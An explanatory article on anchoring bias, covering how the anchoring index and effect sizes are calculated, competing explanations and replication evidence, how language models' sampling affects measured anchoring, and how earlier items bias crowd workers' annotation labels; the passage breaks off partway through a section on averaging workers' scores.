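# Anchoring in Crowd Workers and Language Models

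## What anchoring is and how it is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a number seen earlier. A shopper who sees a coat marked at 400 euros will tend to value it more highly than one who sees the same coat marked at 150. Psychologists call the earlier number the anchor, and the effect became famous because it occurs even when the anchor is irrelevant to the question. Ratings and labels can also act as anchors, which matters when paid workers or language models score texts or images.

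Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked participants to estimate various percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. For the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

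The wheel's numbers, 10 and 65, are irrelevant anchors because they carry no information about the United Nations, so nobody had a reason to move toward them. An informative anchor is presented as evidence, such as a figure from a source said to be reliable, and moving toward it may be sensible. The 1974 article describes the wheel experiment in a single paragraph. It gives no group sizes and no measure of how widely the answers varied, and it mentions no group that made its estimates without a wheel. All three omissions limit what anyone can calculate from the result.

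### The standard procedure and its variants

Most later experiments kept the two steps, a comparison question followed by an estimate. *Anchoring effect*, a handbook chapter by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a classroom version. Participants first judge whether the mean winter temperature in Antarctica is higher or lower than −17°C, and then give their best estimate of it. The instructions stress that a random device picked the −17. Otherwise participants could reasonably take the number for a hint, since people who mention a figure in conversation usually have a reason to. To choose the anchors, the experimenter first asks a calibration group the questions without anchors, and then typically sets the anchors one standard deviation above and below that group's mean. Two versions of the questionnaire swap the high and low anchors between questions, so that the effect of an easy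 or odd question is not mistaken for anchoring.

The comparison question makes people consider the anchor as a possible answer, so the experiment cannot show whether merely seeing the number would have been enough to affect their estimates. Several designs omit the question. In one that Mussweiler and colleagues describe, estate agents valued a house from a ten-page booklet that included an informative anchor, a listing price of either $65,900 or $83,900. In another, participants copied out five pages of numbers between 4,421 and 4,579 and then estimated how many students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years. People can also supply the anchor themselves. When asked for the freezing point of vodka, many start from the 0°C of water and go down. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project that repeated 13 psychological effects in 36 samples, Klein, Ratliff and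 colleagues (2014) gave participants the anchoring information and then asked only for the estimate, using four quantities such as the height of Mount Everest.

The Open Anchoring Quest, a database described in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022), shows how much these choices vary. It holds 88,914 estimates from 96 studies, on 412 different questions. For each estimate, it records whether the anchor was openly random, given without explanation, relevant to the question or self-generated, whether there was a comparison question, whether the answer scale had limits, and whether participants earned money for accuracy. Röseler and colleagues note that any two experiments will almost always differ in such details. A result from one procedure therefore does not automatically carry over to another, and researchers still dispute whether a number that people merely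 come across affects their estimates at all.

### The anchoring index

Because procedures varied so much, researchers needed a common measure of anchoring, and most studies still use the one from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a collection of classic experiments rebuilt for AI agents, reports that the original study had 156 Berkeley students and 15 quantities to estimate. A calibration group of 53 students made estimates without anchors, and the other 103 saw anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the calibration group's estimates. Only about 15% of people would therefore have gone below a low anchor unprompted, which made "low" comparable across quantities. For the length of the Mississippi, *What have I just done?* gives the anchors as 70 and 2,000 miles.

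The anchoring index compares two distances:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the choice of anchor made no difference to the median estimate. An index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors, as happens when people repeat the number they saw. The index can go below 0 if estimates move away from the anchors.

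The mean index in Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment was 0.49. Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, found 0.61 among players of a mobile forecasting game, who saw either a high or a low past value before predicting quantities such as flight times and share prices. They describe this as adjusting to roughly 60 percent of the size of the anchor, which is an easy mistake to make. The index divides the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between their anchors, so it does not show how large any single estimate is relative to its anchor. In the wheel experiment, for example, the low group's median estimate was two and a half times its anchor.

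A single language model can score at both ends of the scale, depending on the questions. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B had a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and of 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The model gave the correct answer when it had learned one, and roughly repeated the anchor when there was no answer to learn. An index of 0 can therefore come from knowledge of the particular question as easily as from a general resistance to anchors, so it makes little sense to report an index without describing the questions used to measure it.

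The index also doesn't show which anchor had the stronger effect. To measure that, the experimenter needs a control group that answers the same question without an anchor. The index for each anchor is then the distance from the control median to the anchored median, divided by the distance from the control median to the anchor. Suppose the control median for the African countries question had been 40%. The low anchor would score (25 − 40) ÷ (10 − 40) = 0.50 and the high anchor (45 − 40) ÷ (65 − 40) = 0.20, so the low anchor would have had the stronger effect. If the control median had been 30%, the scores would be 0.25 and 0.43, and the high anchor would have had the stronger effect. The overall index is 0.36 in both cases. Tversky and Kahneman report no control median, so readers can't tell which anchor had the stronger effect in their experiment.

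Researchers sometimes have to improvise a baseline. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* uses the separate indices, but people in its pre-survey struggled to estimate how common such diseases were without any cue, so it replaced the control median with an officially reported rate. If the public's unprompted guess would have been far from that rate, the formula wrongly counts the difference as anchoring. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* instead collects each person's own estimate before showing the anchor. Its participants then moved by about 24% of their first estimate after a high anchor and 18% after a low one. The shift after low anchors was probably smaller because the quantities could not fall below zero. A drawback of this design is that people may hold on to a number they have just committed to. A control is easier to get with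 language models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) asks a model the same question with and without an instruction to compare the quantity with a given number first.

When a quantity ranges over several orders of magnitude, another adjustment is to calculate the index from logarithms. If the anchors are 100 and 10,000 and the median estimates are 500 and 2,000, the ordinary index is 1,500 ÷ 9,900, or 0.15. The logarithmic index is 0.30, because the estimates differ by a factor of 4 and the anchors by a factor of 100. The study of foodborne disease avoids logarithms on the ground that they distort the data. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses them, with anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. Either choice is defensible, but the two kinds of index are not directly comparable.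 The 2026 paper also subtracts the index for irrelevant anchors from the index for informative ones. The difference should be clearly above zero for a judge who does not know the answer but weighs evidence sensibly, and zero for one who accepts any number offered.

### How the index differs from a standardised effect size

Psychologists more often report Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups (the typical distance of an answer from its group's mean). In one question from *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, people who saw the low anchor gave a mean estimate of 14.9 (standard deviation 15.4), and people who saw the high anchor gave a mean of 64.4 (standard deviation 69.0). The means differ by 49.5 and the pooled standard deviation is about 50, so d is 1.00.

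Cohen's d divides the gap between the groups by the spread of estimates within them, whereas the anchoring index divides the gap by the distance between the anchors. If the estimates in each wheel group had a standard deviation of 10 points, a gap of 20 between the means would give a d of 2, which is very large. With a standard deviation of 40, d would be 0.5, but the index would be the same. d cannot be calculated for the actual experiment because the article gives neither standard deviations nor means (Mussweiler and colleagues call the 25 and 45 means, but they are medians).

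Standardising puts answers in miles, degrees and dollars on one scale, so they can be averaged across questions. *Anchoring Revisited* converts every answer into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average answer to that question. The average z-score was 0.45 after high anchors and −0.52 after low ones.

The conclusion can depend on which standard deviation is used to standardise the effect. Yasseri and Reher divided the gap between their high and low groups by the control group's standard deviation, and found that the standardised effect (d) grew as the anchors moved further apart and then levelled off. When they divided the same gap by the standard deviation of the anchored groups, the effect rose and then fell. Some players followed the extreme anchors and others backed away from them, so the answers scattered more and the standardised effect shrank,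 although the raw gap did not. This problem is worse with language models, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time has a tiny standard deviation, and even a trivial shift will produce a huge d.

### Order effects and framing effects

Order effects and framing effects often occur alongside anchoring. An order effect is a change in a judgment caused by the position of an item, or of an answer option, in a sequence. For example, a teacher who marks an average essay right after a brilliant one may give it a lower mark than if they had marked it first. A framing effect is a change in a judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words. For example, shoppers may prefer minced beef labelled "80% lean" to the same beef labelled "20% fat".

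A judgment shows assimilation when it moves toward its context and contrast when it moves away. The teacher's lower mark for the average essay is an example of contrast. If the brilliant essay had instead put the teacher in a generous mood and raised the next mark, that would be assimilation. Anchoring normally means assimilation toward a number, which gives a positive anchoring index. Order effects can be either assimilation or contrast.

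Anchoring can overlap with order effects. If a teacher's previous mark, say 95 out of 100, raises the next mark, the result is both an order effect and an anchoring effect. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of school students five seconds to estimate a product. The group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512 (the answer is 40,320). The order presumably affected the estimates through an anchor, the subtotal that students had reached when time ran out. Framing can also overlap with anchoring when the wording contains numbers. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment that asks about daily television viewing, with answer options that start at either "up to half an hour" or "up to two and a half hours". People report more viewing on the higher scale. The scale is part of the wording, but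 respondents can also infer from it which amounts the questioner considers normal.

### What crowd work is

Crowd workers do short tasks for pay through online platforms, the best known of which is Amazon Mechanical Turk. A researcher or company posts a batch of tasks, such as labeling photographs, rating answers from 1 to 5, or filling in surveys, and sets a fixed price for each task. Workers choose which tasks to do and may complete hundreds in one sitting. The researcher or company then accepts or rejects the work. Psychologists also recruit participants through these platforms. In the project by Klein and colleagues, 1,000 of the 6,344 participants were Mechanical Turk workers.

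Customers usually buy several judgments of each item and take the average or the majority, expecting individual errors to cancel out. This works for independent errors. If every worker sees the same anchor, they all err in the same direction, and hiring more of them only makes the wrong figure look more certain.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. An anchor in the question can affect the answer because all these probabilities depend on the text that contains it.

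Picking a token at random according to the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the answers 25, 35 and 45 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1 they stay the same. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 0, by convention, the program always picks the most likely answer. Above 0, the same question can get different answers on different calls. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found less of this variation in GPT-4 and GPT-4o than in the older GPT-3.5. When the hints in that study were irrelevant to the question, random variation seemed to outweigh any anchoring.

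A temperature of 0 removes the noise but can also hide the effect. If a high anchor changes the three probabilities above to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the most likely answer is still 25. A researcher who looks only at the answers will then record an index of 0, even though the probability-weighted average has risen from 30 to 32.5. With some models, researchers can read the probabilities directly, usually as logarithms (log-probabilities), and see such a shift without sampling. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) does this with the wheel question, among others. On its scale, a difference of about 0.69 means that an answer has become twice as likely. The paper leaves the wheel question out of its totals because the experiment is so famous that it may well appear in a model's training text.

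A base model and its instruction-tuned version can respond differently to the same anchor. The base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a quiz question with another quiz question. Instruction tuning trains the model further, on examples of good replies and often on people's ratings of replies, so that it answers what it is asked. This changes the probabilities of its outputs. Some of the ratings come from crowd workers, whose own anchoring may therefore affect the model.

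Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the final number depends on that reasoning as well as the prompt. A model may list the African member states from memory and ignore the wheel, or it may start from the 65 and work downward. Because two runs can reason differently and reach different numbers, the log-probability of an answer after one piece of reasoning describes only that run. To measure the model's overall tendency, a researcher has to go back to sampling many complete answers.

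## Why irrelevant numbers move people, and how well the effect replicates

When Jacowitz and Kahneman asked students for the length of the Mississippi (roughly 2,300 miles), the median estimate was 800 miles with no anchor, 300 miles after an anchor of 70, and 1,500 miles after an anchor of 2,000. Psychologists agree that shifts like these happen, but after fifty years they still disagree about why. Five explanations have serious support. They overlap, and more than one may be right, but they lead to different predictions about when the effect should grow, shrink or vanish.

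### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, move away from it, and stop too soon. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) breaks this process into steps. A person given an anchor of 70 miles first decides whether it is too low or too high. They then move to a new value, say 200 miles, and check whether it seems reasonable. If it doesn't, they keep moving until they reach one that does. Someone who would accept anything from 300 to 2,500 miles will stop near 300 when coming from below and near 2,500 when coming from above.

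If adjustment explains anchoring, people who try harder should move further from the anchor. Early evidence didn't support this. Paying for accuracy made no difference in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, and a 2002 review by Chapman and Johnson concluded that incentives reduce anchoring "very little if at all". As a result, many researchers rejected adjustment as an explanation.

Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich revived the adjustment explanation for anchors that people supply themselves. For example, an American who doesn't know when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and count forward. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich asked participants to describe their thinking, and found that they mentioned adjusting only from self-generated anchors. In two further studies,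 participants nodded or shook their heads while answering, because nodding was expected to make people more willing to accept a value. Participants who nodded stayed closer to the anchor, but again only when they had generated it themselves. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Epley and Gilovich concluded that people stop at the first plausible value unless they are both able and willing to look for a better one.

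Simmons and colleagues thought that paying people for accuracy would make them adjust further from an anchor if they knew which way to adjust. Suppose you have to guess how many hairs a buffalo has, after seeing an anchor of 500,000. You might try 520,000. An offer of money for accuracy gives you no reason to go higher, because the answer may be below 500,000. If the anchor is 10 hairs, you know the answer is higher, so the money gives you a reason to keep going. In their experiments, incentives increased the distance between anchor and estimate when participants were sure of the direction, whether they came up with the anchor themselves or were given it. The older null results are therefore weaker evidence against adjustment than they seemed.

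People may also stop adjusting early because a large adjustment feels extreme. In one study in Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons's *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), participants adjusted less after considering whether an outcome would fall within a small distance of the anchor than after considering a larger distance. This helps to explain why people adjust too little even when they know the right direction.

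A stricter test comes from Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, who wrote the theory down as a formula. Adjustment grows by one step after each pause, until the person has made all the steps they are going to make:

adjustment = number of steps completed × length of a step

If people adjust from an anchor in steps, a tight deadline should leave their estimates closer to it. For example, someone who starts at 70 miles and moves 100 miles every two seconds will reach 370 after six seconds and 570 after ten. Four studies with 898 participants found no such effect. All four were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their analysis plan in advance. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing anchors of half or twice the true length. The time limit cut the median time from 266 to 124 seconds. High and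 low anchors produced estimates 1,629 km apart with the limit and 1,507 km apart without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Röseler and colleagues concede that people in a hurry may take their steps faster, which would hide the effect in any one study.

Other evidence is more favorable to the adjustment theory. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports an experiment on 1,968 people that varied many features of the task. Anchoring increased when participants were under cognitive load, meaning they had less attention to spare. Its abstract describes the overall pattern as more consistent with adjustment than with selective accessibility, the theory that had largely replaced it. The failure seems limited to the simple version of adjustment, in which people move steadily away from the anchor until time runs out.

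### Selective accessibility

In 1997, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that anchors affect estimates through the facts people recall, not through adjustment. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles, people test the possibility that it is 2,000 miles long, mostly by looking for facts that fit, such as that the river crosses much of the country and has several big cities on it. When they then make their own estimate, these facts come to mind first, and the estimate ends up near the anchor.

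On the selective accessibility account, the effect depends on which facts the comparison question brings to mind, as well as on the number in it. In an experiment testing this, 615 Mechanical Turk workers estimated the average summer temperature in New York. Their average estimate was 82.2°F without an anchor and 85.5°F when they had first considered whether the summer average was above or below 102°F. When they had considered whether the *annual* average was above or below 102°F, it was 82.4°F, almost the same as with no anchor. Selective accessibility can explain this because someone wondering whether a whole year could average 102°F thinks of summer days, which they would have thought of anyway when asked about summer. If people simply adjusted downward from 102°F, both versions of the question should have raised the estimate.

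Other tests have failed to support the theory. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) report five experiments in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*. Four used an existing test that the researchers regarded as a signature of the mechanism, and the fifth used a different method. None gave evidence for selective accessibility. Röseler and colleagues cite this work when they call the model falsified. I think that conclusion would be too strong even if the failures were beyond dispute.

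Harris and colleagues themselves conclude that some earlier tests of the theory had a weak theoretical basis, and they advise against using those tests. If a test doesn't follow from a theory, failing it can't refute the theory. Selective accessibility has lost much of its support, but the New York result still needs an explanation.

### Scale distortion

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued in 2012 that an anchor changes how people use numbers but not how they picture the object. Someone who has just estimated a raccoon's weight has been thinking in small numbers of pounds, so 1,000 pounds sounds enormous. When they then estimate a giraffe's weight, they imagine the same animal as they would have otherwise but give a lower number.

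This theory predicts that any number on the same scale will affect an estimate, even if the number described something else. Frederick and Mochon found that people gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight after estimating a raccoon's. They also found that an anchor moved estimates of a camera's price about as much when people had compared it with a GPS device's price as when they had compared it with the camera's. Selective accessibility does not easily explain either result, because facts about raccoons and GPS devices are little help in judging giraffes and cameras.

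The distortion should also be brief, since the next number on the same scale would distort it again. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this on 512 people in Prague. For each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, an on-screen slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether the object's size in metres was larger or smaller. They made their estimates only after all 13 comparisons, so twelve other questions came between each anchor and its estimate. Going from the lowest possible anchor to the highest still raised an estimate by about 234 metres. The anchor for the object estimated just before made a difference of only 18 metres, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

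Scale distortion therefore can't be the main cause of anchoring in the standard procedure, unless people had already formed their estimates during the comparisons and remembered them. Bahník still thinks scale distortion best explains how one estimate affects the next, as with the raccoon and the giraffe, although that effect is much smaller. Selective accessibility fits the Prague results easily, and adjustment fits them if people remembered the anchors.

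### Rational use of limited thinking time

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Quentin Huys accept that people adjust their estimates away from the anchor, and ask how long a sensible person would keep adjusting. Each adjustment takes time and, on average, improves the estimate by less than the one before. It makes sense to stop when the expected improvement from the next adjustment isn't worth the time it takes.

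A simplified example shows how this leaves a bias. Suppose an anchor is 1,000 miles from the best estimate a person could reach, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining distance. If the time for one adjustment is worth 50 miles of accuracy, they should stop after seven adjustments, with about 210 miles left. If their time is worth twice as much, they should stop after four, with about 410 miles left. Both estimates are biased toward the anchor, but further adjustment would not have been worth the time.

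The theory's distinctive claim is that people trade accuracy against time, so anchoring should increase when time is expensive and decrease when errors are. Lieder and colleagues reported in 2018 that people did rely more on anchors when time was costly. Röseler and colleagues object that the task was so unlike a normal anchoring experiment that the result may not be anchoring at all. Their own second study gave 290 people between 4 and 22 seconds to estimate the distance between two cities, and the time allowed made no difference. But participants could answer only in the last two seconds, so nobody could save time by stopping early. That makes the study a poor test of whether people weigh the cost of time. (Higher anchors also led to *lower* estimates in this study, which is contrast rather than assimilation. Participants answered by clicking on a line with the anchor marked on it, and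 this may have pushed them away from it.)

Evidence is mixed on whether incentives for accuracy reduce anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results), associates incentives with smaller anchoring effects, but the metastudy found that they made little or no difference. The experiments with incentives in the meta-analysis may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the metastudy is probably the better guide.

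### Taking the number as a hint

If respondents take the anchor for a hint, it makes sense for them to combine it with their own guess, giving more weight to whichever is more certain:

estimate = (1 − w) × own guess + w × anchor

w = s² ÷ (s² + h²)

Here s is the person's uncertainty about their own guess and h is their uncertainty about the hint, both as standard deviations. Someone whose own guess is 800 miles, with s = 400 and h = 800, gives the hint a weight w of 0.2 and answers 1,040. If they knew less about rivers, so that s was 800, w would be 0.5 and the answer would be 1,400. If everyone reasoned like this with the same w, the anchoring index would equal w.

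The metastudy found less anchoring among people who thought they knew more about the question. This fits the hint explanation, but it also fits adjustment, because someone who knows little will accept a wider range of values and stop adjusting sooner. A better test uses a number that people can see is random. Under the hint explanation, the uncertainty h is then effectively infinite, w is zero, and the anchor should have no effect.

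Experiments on prices have had mixed results. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for various products, and then the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered much more. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis ran a similar experiment with 79 students in 2012, but rolled dice in front of them to get the number, and found no effect. Ioannidis and Offerman also used dice in 2020 and found no effect. Seeing that the number was random may explain the difference, but these two experiments also asked about selling prices instead of buying prices. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had suggested.

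Two results count against the hint explanation. In a 1999 experiment with social security numbers, Chapman and Johnson asked participants whether they had found the anchor informative. The anchors had a weaker effect on the third or so who said yes than on the others. Bahník's slot machine also produced a large effect, although he told participants the range of possible numbers in advance and showed the wheels spinning. He acknowledges that participants couldn't check the machine and may not have trusted it. Dice are harder to dismiss as a trick because people can watch them land.

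### Many Labs

Many Labs, a replication project by Klein and colleagues, included four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions. For one question, some participants read that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and others read that it is lower than 45,500 feet, and then they all estimated its height. The other questions were about the population of Chicago, the distance from San Francisco to New York, and the number of babies born each day in the United States. The effect appeared on all four, with Cohen's d ranging from about 1.2 for the distance to about 2.5 for the births, compared with 0.93 in the original study.

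The raw difference between the high and low groups was smaller than in the original study on every question, even though these figures suggest that anchoring had become stronger. Cohen's d can grow while the difference shrinks if the spread of answers within the groups shrinks proportionally more. For example, if two groups' estimates of a distance differ by 1,200 miles, with a standard deviation of 1,300, d is 0.92. If a replication finds a difference of 1,000 miles and a standard deviation of 500, d is 2.0. The wording in Many Labs may well have reduced the spread, since someone who has just learned that a distance is over 1,500 miles has no reason to guess 900.

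Klein and colleagues also pointed out that the original figure was calculated differently, from the average correlation (r) between anchor and estimate across 15 questions. The usual conversion is d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²), which turns a correlation of 0.42 into a d of 0.93. An average over 15 questions isn't directly comparable with separate results for four of them, so the larger numbers don't show that people have become easier to anchor.

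Of the 36 samples, 27 took part in laboratories and 9 online. The setting made little difference to the project's overall results. Most of the differences between kinds of sample were small ones on the anchoring questions, perhaps because some groups knew more than others about Chicago or Everest. These results are encouraging for studies of anchoring in crowd workers.

However, Many Labs does not show whether irrelevant anchors affect people's estimates. Its anchors were true statements about the answer, so participants had good reason to use them.

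### The wider record

Another worry is that researchers publish experiments that work and leave out the ones that don't. The Open Anchoring Quest, a database of 21,359 participants, helps address this because it includes unpublished studies. Röseler and colleagues found no difference in anchoring between published and unpublished studies, or between preregistered studies and others. The database is less useful for studying incentives, because only 694 of the participants earned money for accurate estimates.

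*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers more experiments but works from their summary results. It pools 2,601 effects, 1,280 of them comparisons of high with low anchors, and finds an average of 0.825 on Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. The average remains large after allowing for publication bias. But about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one experiment. The effect is smaller, or absent, when the anchor is a random number, when it is a different kind of quantity from the answer, or when people only come across it in passing. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment, which made anchoring famous, used apparently random numbers, which on this evidence are among the less reliable anchors.

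In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues used more than 50,000 estimates to check whether people who follow the anchor on one question also follow it on others. They found no evidence that susceptibility to anchoring is a stable trait. A company therefore couldn't use a short anchoring test to pick out resistant workers, and reported links between anchoring and intelligence or personality deserve suspicion.

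### Numbers seen in passing

An incidental anchor is a number that is present when someone makes a judgment, although no question or hint refers to it. In 2008, Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that such numbers affect estimates. In one study, people predicted a larger share of sales for a phone called the P97 than for one called the P17. If this were generally true, almost any number on a worker's screen could distort a rating.

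Later research has not supported the finding. A second Many Labs project repeated the phone study with more than 6,000 people and found essentially no effect. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) re-examined the evidence and rejected the claim. It notes that David Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments. A 2006 experiment found that price estimates made under time pressure were influenced by numbers flashed too quickly for people to notice, but a later replication failed.

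Bahník also says that studies supporting numeric priming tend not to replicate. Numeric priming is the idea that a number affects estimates just by being fresh in the mind, as when participants copied out pages of numbers before estimating cancer cases. The evidence for anchoring is much stronger when people have to compare the anchor with the answer or have some reason to think the anchor is relevant.

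### Predictions in a mobile game

Most of these experiments used trivia questions in artificial settings. Yasseri and Reher instead ran theirs inside a mobile forecasting game. The 549 players didn't know they were in an experiment and made about 13,000 predictions on 62 questions. Everyone saw one hint, such as how long a flight from Toronto to Paris had taken the previous Thursday. Players could unlock a second hint, which gave either the longest or the shortest flight time over ten days, chosen at random.

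The two groups' predictions differed clearly on 41 of the 42 standard questions, and the result on the other was borderline. Yasseri and Reher describe this as irrational reliance on the hints, but the hints were true and usually relevant. A player who learns that the flight recently took 6 hours 51 minutes has some reason to predict a longer time than one who learns that it took 6 hours 23 minutes. The experiment shows that selective information moves predictions outside the laboratory, but it can't show how much of the movement was a mistake. Eight other questions came with an irrelevant first hint, and players generally didn't follow it.

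Another twelve questions replaced the factual second hint with an invented forecast, such as "Sally from PTF's prediction" for a share price (PTF is Play the Future, the game). These forecasts moved players' answers more than the facts did, and made the answers more alike. The hint explanation predicts this, because a forecast is a direct claim about the answer, whereas last week's highest price is only indirect evidence. Scale distortion doesn't predict it, because a price in dollars should distort the scale equally whatever its source. However, the forecasts and facts were used with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

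### Participants who have seen the experiment before

Researchers often reuse the classic anchoring questions, so regular workers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk, who take part in many studies, may have seen them before. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015), Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues asked people who had completed 12 tasks for Many Labs to do them again a few days, a week or a month later. The effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially for people who were in a different condition than before.

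This could plausibly happen with anchoring. Someone who learned last week that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, and learns today that it is lower than 45,500, has two anchors pulling their estimate in opposite directions. They may also remember their earlier answer or have looked up the right one. But the overall drop covers all 12 tasks, so it doesn't show how much anchoring in particular declines.

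General experience seems to protect people from anchoring less than having seen the same question before. In the prediction game, players who answered more than half of the experiment's questions were about as susceptible to the hints as those who answered fewer, and players with a better record before the experiment showed no reliable advantage. Each question was about a new event, so players had no earlier answer to recall. A researcher who reuses the famous anchoring questions on a platform may therefore find a weak effect, even if the same workers would still follow an anchor in an unfamiliar task.

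## How earlier items shift crowd workers' later judgments

When crowd workers label a series of items, their earlier judgments can anchor their later ones. Someone who has just scored one translation 90 out of 100 must score the next on the same scale with the 90 still in mind. If the items come in random order, the 90 is an irrelevant anchor because it gives no information about the next translation. Some platforms also display other people's ratings or suggested labels, but workers can produce anchors themselves without seeing either.

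An earlier item can push later labels in either direction. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) consider assimilation, contrast and the gambler's fallacy as explanations. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random sequence must quickly even out. For example, a worker who expects about half the answers to be "yes" may lean toward "no" after a few yeses.

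Workers sometimes notice the effect. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they might have otherwise.

### Measuring the effect of the previous label

Mathur and colleagues looked for sequence effects in four existing datasets, using a regression that predicts each label from the true score and the worker's previous label:

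label = β0 + β1 × previous label + β2 × true score + error

For most of the datasets, the true score is an expert's label. If workers judge each item on its own, β1 is zero. A positive β1 means that labels move toward the previous label, as with anchoring, and a negative β1 means that they move away from it. Either contrast or the gambler's fallacy could make β1 negative, and the regression can't be used to distinguish them.

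The test works only if good and bad items are shuffled. If a batch puts all its good translations first, high labels will tend to follow high labels even if workers forget each translation as soon as they score it. Including the true score should correct for this, but experts make mistakes too, and any differences in quality they miss will affect β1. Shuffling solves the problem because a good item is then no more likely to follow a good one than a bad one.

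Generous workers can also produce a misleading β1 because they give high labels to both an item and its neighbor. Mathur and colleagues therefore controlled for how often each worker answered "true" in the two-answer tasks and standardized each worker's translation scores.

| Task | Items per batch | β1 for the better workers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 20 | −0.169 |
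| Which of two events happened first? | 10 | −0.567 |
| How much anger, joy and so on does a headline express? | 10 | −0.01 (no reliable effect) |
| How much of the meaning does a translation keep? | 100 | +0.030 |

The first two tasks have only two possible answers, so their coefficients are changes in log-odds and are not comparable in size with the others. To see what −0.567 means, imagine a worker who has a 50% chance of choosing a particular answer after giving the opposite one. After giving that same answer, the chance falls to 36%. Workers who gave every item the same label hid this effect. When the analysis included them, neither coefficient differed reliably from zero. (The paper's text calls both negative, but its table gives the one for event order as +0.198.)

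The headline task may have shown no effect because workers rated seven things about each headline, so six other ratings came between one anger score and the next. The dataset was also small.

In the translation task, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the current score by only 0.03 standard deviations. The effect was about three times as strong in the first third of a batch as in the last, perhaps because workers were still learning how to use the scale. Among workers who had failed the quality checks, the effect (β1) was 0.192 and did not decline steadily over the batch.

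The 0.03 is probably an underestimate. The translations had no expert scores, so Mathur and colleagues used the average score from at least 15 good workers as the true score. All the workers on a batch saw its translations in the same order, so that average includes any bias they shared, and the regression counts that bias as translation quality.

### Why hiring more workers does not remove the bias

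Researchers commonly shuffle the items once, when they create a batch, and give every worker the same order. Suppose two translations, X and Y, both have a true score of 60 out of 100, and workers' scores shift up or down by a tenth of how far the previous translation's true score is above or below 50. X follows a translation with a true score of 90, so workers score it 4 points too high on average. Y follows one with a true score of 10, so they score it 4 points too low on average. Individual scores also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10.

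The random error in each average has a standard deviation of 10 ÷ √25 = 2 points with 25 workers and 1 point with 100. But with more workers, the averages still settle at 64 for X and 56 for Y, because everyone saw X after the good translation and Y after the bad one.

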